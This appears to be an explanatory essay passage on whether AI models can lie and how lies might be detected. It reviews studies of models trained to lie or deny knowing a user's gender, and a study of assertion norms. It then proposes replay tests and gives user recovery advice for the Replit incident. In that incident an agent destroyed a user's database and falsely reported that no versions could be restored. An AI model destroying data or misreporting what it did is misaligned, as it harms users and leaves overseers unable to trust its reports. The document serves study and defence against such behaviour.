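All of this assumes that the model has beliefs. Critics can object that a language model has no settled beliefs, only a tendency to produce different sentences in different contexts. If so, the model's neutral answer in MASK would not reflect its real view any more than its answer under pressure does.

Ren and colleagues accept that the question is open and define a belief modestly, as an answer that a model gives consistently, including to related questions, when it isn't under pressure. Larger models pass these checks more often, so the objection is weaker for them than for small ones. If a model's neutral answers vary, that result is also useful, because a model without a settled answer can't be hiding one.

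Even if a model makes a claim consistently, it may only have learned to produce the words. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model trained to write that the sky is green might be lying, might have come to believe it, or might just have learned to produce that sentence. They examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Some earlier results on lie detectors, both good and bad, may therefore have come from models that weren't lying.

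To check their own models, the researchers tested whether a belief affected unrelated work. They had trained some models to treat the user as a woman or as a man, and to deny knowing the user's gender. They then asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, in which the verb ending depends on the speaker's gender. One model used the feminine "allée" but still denied knowing the user's gender when asked. On new tasks like this, the trained assumption appeared 60% of the time with one base model and 78% with the other. These results are far from perfect, but applying an assumption to a new task is better evidence of a belief than repeating a sentence.

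The researchers acknowledge that testing a lie detector is circular. To prove that it works, they need cases where the model demonstrably didn't believe what it said, and showing that is already a form of lie detection. They can therefore study only lies that leave some visible sign, perhaps in the reasoning or in a verb ending, and the test excludes any that are better hidden.

*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) examines whether models understand that making a statement normally commits the speaker to believing it. It uses a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, since it can rain without the speaker knowing, but nobody can sensibly assert it. The researchers gave 12 models 200 sentences of this type, spoken by a fictional woman called Robin. The models generally judged them less sensible than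 ordinary sentences but more sensible than outright contradictions, as people do. The models also accepted the sentences much more often when Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, which doesn't commit her to believing it.

The models seemed to reach these judgements by recalling a rule about assertion. Moore's name appeared in more than 89% of some models' reasoning texts. But the models applied the rule inconsistently. When Zheng and colleagues asked what Robin could say if she disbelieved good evidence of rain, the models had her say that it wasn't raining. When they were given Moore's sentence and asked who might say it, they accepted the same Robin as a possible speaker.

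The experiment was about Robin, so it doesn't show whether a model's own statements express beliefs. It does undermine the argument that a model must mean what it asserts because it can explain what asserting involves. A model may describe the norm perfectly and still write "All versions are destroyed" without expressing any belief. The tests only need to show whether the information that the data was recoverable guided anything the agent did, which doesn't require settling whether models have beliefs in the human sense. If the agent avoided overwriting a checkpoint that it said didn't exist, that would be hard to explain as ignorance.

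### Testing the Replit agent's statement

Nobody has published tests of this kind on the agent that told Lemkin his database was lost. At least Replit and Anthropic could have run all of them in July 2025. A replay here means giving the same model the original conversation up to just before the false statement and letting it continue.

| Test | What an investigator would need | How to read the result |
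|---|---|---|
| Ask a fresh copy, with no accusation, whether a rollback restores the database | The same model, tools and instructions | Right: the information was available, which makes ignorance unlikely. Wrong: ignorance or hallucination |
| Replay the conversation 100 times | Every message and tool result | Scattered answers favour hallucination. Identical ones leave all three open |
| Replay it with the rollback guide in context | The documents the agent originally had | A corrected answer favours ignorance. A persistent error favours hallucination or strategy |
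| Replay it with instructions that reward a quick finish, then with ones that reward recovery | Replit's original instructions | An answer that follows the reward favours strategy |
| Read the reasoning and measure the activations | Any saved reasoning, and the model's weights | Knowledge of the rollback, withheld for a purpose, favours strategy |

Lemkin's screenshots aren't enough for any of the replays. Replit would have to supply the complete log and the agent's instructions, and only Anthropic could examine the activations. The activations needn't have been saved, because running the recorded text through the same model would largely reproduce them. A newer Claude model would be a poor substitute for the original, since its training text probably covers the rollback feature and the incident.

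If the fresh copy gave the right answer while the original conversation kept producing the wrong one, the cause could be strategy or the angry tone. To find out which, the investigator could remove the accusations while keeping the incentives, and then do the reverse. If calmer wording fixed the answer, the agent had probably been acting out a disaster story.

The agent's claim that it had destroyed all the versions is easier to investigate, because the tool log could explain much of it. If the agent never requested a list of versions, it made the claim without grounds, which favours hallucination. If a faulty tool returned an empty list, the agent had a decent reason to believe the claim, which favours ignorance. If the log shows a full list just before the claim, ignorance is ruled out, and the investigator would have to use the replays to decide between hallucination and strategy.

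### What a user can do

Someone whose data has just disappeared only needs to know whether the agent is wrong, not why. The first step is to stop the agent from making further changes, since a repair attempt could destroy the remaining data.

The next step is to ask for evidence. "Which command or page shows that?" is a better question than "Are you sure?" because the user can check the answer. "Why did you lie?" is likely to produce little more than an apology. An agent that cites a failed command has shown only that one method failed. It also helps to ask separately what the agent, the user and the hosting company can each restore.

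The provider's documentation is better evidence than the agent's memory of it. Useful search terms include "rollback", "snapshot", "point-in-time restore" and "retention", but a page only helps if it covers the database and not just the code. The answer Lemkin needed was in Replit's public quick-start guide.

If there is a recovery feature, it is safest to try it on a copy, such as a Neon branch. If that isn't possible, the user should save the current state first, because a successful rollback may erase anything added since the deletion.

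Contacting the provider at the same time is worthwhile because old versions may expire within days. Its staff can sometimes recover data that customers can't, as Railway's did for PocketOS.
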